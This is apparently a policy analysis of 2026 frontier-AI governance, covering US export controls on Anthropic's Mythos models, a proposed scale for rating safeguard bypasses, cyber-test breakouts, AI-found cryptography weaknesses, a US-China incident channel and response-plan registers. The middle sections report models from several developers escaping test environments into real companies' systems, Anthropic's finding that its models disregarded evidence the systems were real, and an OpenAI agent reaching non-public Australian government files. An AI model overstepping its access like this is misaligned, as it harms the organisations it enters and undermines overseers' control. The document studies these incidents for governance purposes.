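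Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 about three months late and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

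Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. But Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations got access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government had by then lifted its June export controls, but this was not enough to restore foreign testers' earlier access.

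The order also hurt the US government. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence agency, had lost access to Mythos 5. The agency's staff had been using Anthropic's technology to test the security of internal networks. No international agreement would have fixed this failure of coordination within one government.

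Officials and companies had no shared way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. It would score each method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably score low on what it adds, since weaker models could do the same work. Governments could use the scale to decide when to intervene, but they should check it carefully, because the companies writing it lose money when governments intervene.

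A country can refuse a foreign product, as other countries did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, but it usually can't make another country supply one. In June 2026, countries outside the United States could not keep the models running for their own users.

The University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic forum for such disputes, because existing international export-control groups decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. Either measure could give allies some notice and a chance to present evidence, but would probably not stop a government that believed it faced an urgent threat.

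### Tests that reached real computer systems

Developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack practice targets, usually on networks that should have no internet connection. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cyber tests.

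By 24 July Anthropic had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations, in incidents going back to April. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. It initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review had missed some records. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

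Other organisations had similar accidents. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

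In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent had accessed non-public files and written others to an internal server. OpenAI notified the Australian government and reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

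Australia had much weaker rights to investigate than it would have after an air accident. Under aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, so Indonesia investigated the Lion Air crash and American experts took part. No comparable treaty lets Australia examine the records of an American AI developer. The outside investigation of Anthropic's incidents also depends on the company's consent. Under an agreement with Anthropic, the evaluation nonprofit METR will have wide access to records and employees for an initial eight weeks.

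Independent access is important because Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had been told they were in a simulation and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. A quick first report still lets victims start protecting themselves before anyone knows the full cause, but other developers need the later correction to fix the right problem.

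Tighter legal deadlines for reporting incidents would have made little difference, because a company can't report an incident before discovering it. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying the July cases, but had taken about three months to discover the earliest one. Better monitoring during the tests would have saved far more time.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review within two days, without an order from any regulator. Supporters of polycentric governance hope for this kind of adjustment, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. The Australian intrusion had happened about a month earlier. If OpenAI had discovered it immediately and warned its competitors, they could have started checking their records in June.

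### Findings about encryption

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

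The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice-based standards, but it expects the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The assessment dates from November, so the panel had probably seen the papers before the public did. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

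Anthropic and the reviewers handled this disclosure well. The public could learn almost immediately how worried to be, and because software had checked the proofs, nobody had to take Anthropic's word that they were correct.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also found, but not published, weaknesses in cryptography that people use now, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies told the US government about them, and American officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers.

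The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

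Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a published weakness before banks and hospitals had replaced the encryption. But a bank in Nairobi may rely on the same encryption as one in New York. If the Kenyan government doesn't know the details, the bank knows only that American officials want everyone to hurry, and it can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

Engineers have solved a smaller version of this problem without a world authority. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into internet addresses. Several suppliers prepared repairs in secret and released them on the same day. Encryption is harder to fix this way because replacing it can take years, and a secret that many governments have to keep for that long will probably leak.

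Others may also make the same discovery independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). On that view, governments should expect any secrecy to be temporary and use the time to replace weak encryption.

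Countries that choose different encryption algorithms can still share a weakness. South Korea has chosen its own algorithms to resist quantum computers, but three of the four it selected in 2025 rely on lattices, as American standards do. An improved attack on lattice-based algorithms might therefore weaken both countries' encryption.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel at their Washington summit in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the two leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

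ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical summaries from the two governments. The countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The Chinese summary refers to AI, while the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. This difference could become a problem if one side later argued that an incident involved only ordinary AI.

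In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of important decisions. China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

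The American and Chinese governments had not publicly defined an "incident" by the eve of the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If the OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese government service instead of the Australian one, American officials might have thought the event too minor to report, because nobody was hurt and the agent apparently saw no patient records. Chinese officials might have thought it was espionage. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an event is not a deliberate attack.

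A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise about nuclear accidents. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Nuclear incidents are easier to define than AI incidents, but Washington and Beijing could start with a short list of events to report. It might include any case in which one country's model enters the other's government or power-grid computers without permission.

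The public documents don't name the officials who would answer a call either. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line is of little use if officials can refuse to answer it during a crisis. With AI, there is the further step of the developer telling its government, since the developer will often know about an incident first. American officials could not have warned anyone about Anthropic's January incident until August, when the company itself discovered it.

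The two sides also have not said what should happen after a warning. The affected country might want the developer to stop the model, preserve its records or explain how the intrusion happened. A developer could probably stop a test within minutes, but it might resist giving a rival government records that reveal how its model works.

Trump and Xi were due to develop the idea of an incident channel further in Shenzhen. The day before the summit opened, the governments had still not announced a date for the November round of their AI dialogue. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with that position because it does not regulate anyone, but the speech did not settle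 what the governments would report, who would answer the reports or what would happen next.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

### Response plans before a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments should answer questions like these in advance. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and cover much less about how developers, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would act together if prevention failed.

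Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. A company that slows its work or pays for emergency staff bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood what was at stake.

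The proposed remedy is a register of response plans. A public authority would maintain a set of emergency scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans, look for gaps and organise exercises.

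Suppose that in one scenario a model enters a foreign government's network during a test. The developer might plan to stop all similar tests and call an official at the Commerce Department, but the department's plan might give that official no authority to contact another country. Staff comparing the plans could discover this before a real intrusion and name someone who has that authority.

Companies could file impressive plans that they lack the means or intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests that companies deposit money and lose it if they fail to act when the conditions stated in their plans occur. Exercises would help too, although Mengesha warns that participants may still treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

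Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and recommends starting with national registers, pilots in particular sectors, or agreements between two countries, such as the United States and Britain. The procedures should be compatible so they can be linked later. Even a partial arrangement would reduce uncertainty among those who joined.

The American-Chinese channel supports this approach, since two rivals agreed in principle to exchange warnings without waiting for a treaty. But small arrangements leave out many of the countries that incidents affect. If Washington warned Beijing about a dangerous fault in a model, the September text would not require either to warn Australia. Even a country with one of the best-known testing institutes can lose access to a model, as Britain did with Mythos 5.1.

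A published response plan might have helped allies in June. If the Commerce Department had explained beforehand when it would block foreign access, European organisations could have arranged substitutes and Anthropic could have prepared a way to check users' nationality. But publishing a plan would not have been enough to keep the models available.

### Would a single body have acted faster?

Some of the year's failures had little to do with the number of authorities.

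| Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The June order cut off parts of the NSA | Error inside the US government |
| Users in allied countries lost two models without warning | Secrecy and unilateral action |
| Several intrusions went unnoticed for months | Errors by a developer and its testing partner |
| No common rule made other developers check their tests after OpenAI's disclosure | Fragmentation |
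| Australia had no treaty right to examine OpenAI's records | Fragmentation |
| Washington and Beijing had not publicly defined an incident | Fragmentation |
| Organisations cannot tell which encryption to replace first | Secrecy, which may be partly justified |

A single body with authority over all frontier developers could have been most useful after 21 July, when it could have told them to check their tests that week. Anthropic began its review within two days. News about Meta emerged in August and about Google in September, though some of these companies may have begun their reviews earlier. A duty to pass on alerts could have achieved much the same result without a central body, if every government with a frontier developer had adopted it.

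Anthropic did not know about its January incident, so a central body would not have known either unless it monitored the tests itself. If that body also ran its own tests, it could have had accidents like the British institute's.

In June, the US government acted only three days after Anthropic released the models, so speed was not the main problem. An international body that had to consult several countries would probably have taken longer, but it might have reached a better decision by comparing Fable with other models before withdrawing it. That delay would have been harmful if Amazon's finding had been as dangerous as officials feared.

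National law could let a government act quickly in an emergency and have its decision checked afterward. An emergency order might expire after a few days unless the government showed its evidence to independent experts, including some from allied countries. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts.

Chatham House argues that shared risks require a minimum of global governance, such as monitoring, information sharing and emergency contacts. It warns that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust countries would need in a common crisis. These functions would not require one body to make every decision.

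A world body would face the same choice as the US government over the unpublished encryption findings. It could warn more countries, but each additional government that knew the details would make a leak more likely. It might do better to tell every country which systems to replace first while keeping the weaknesses secret, which the United States and Britain could do now.
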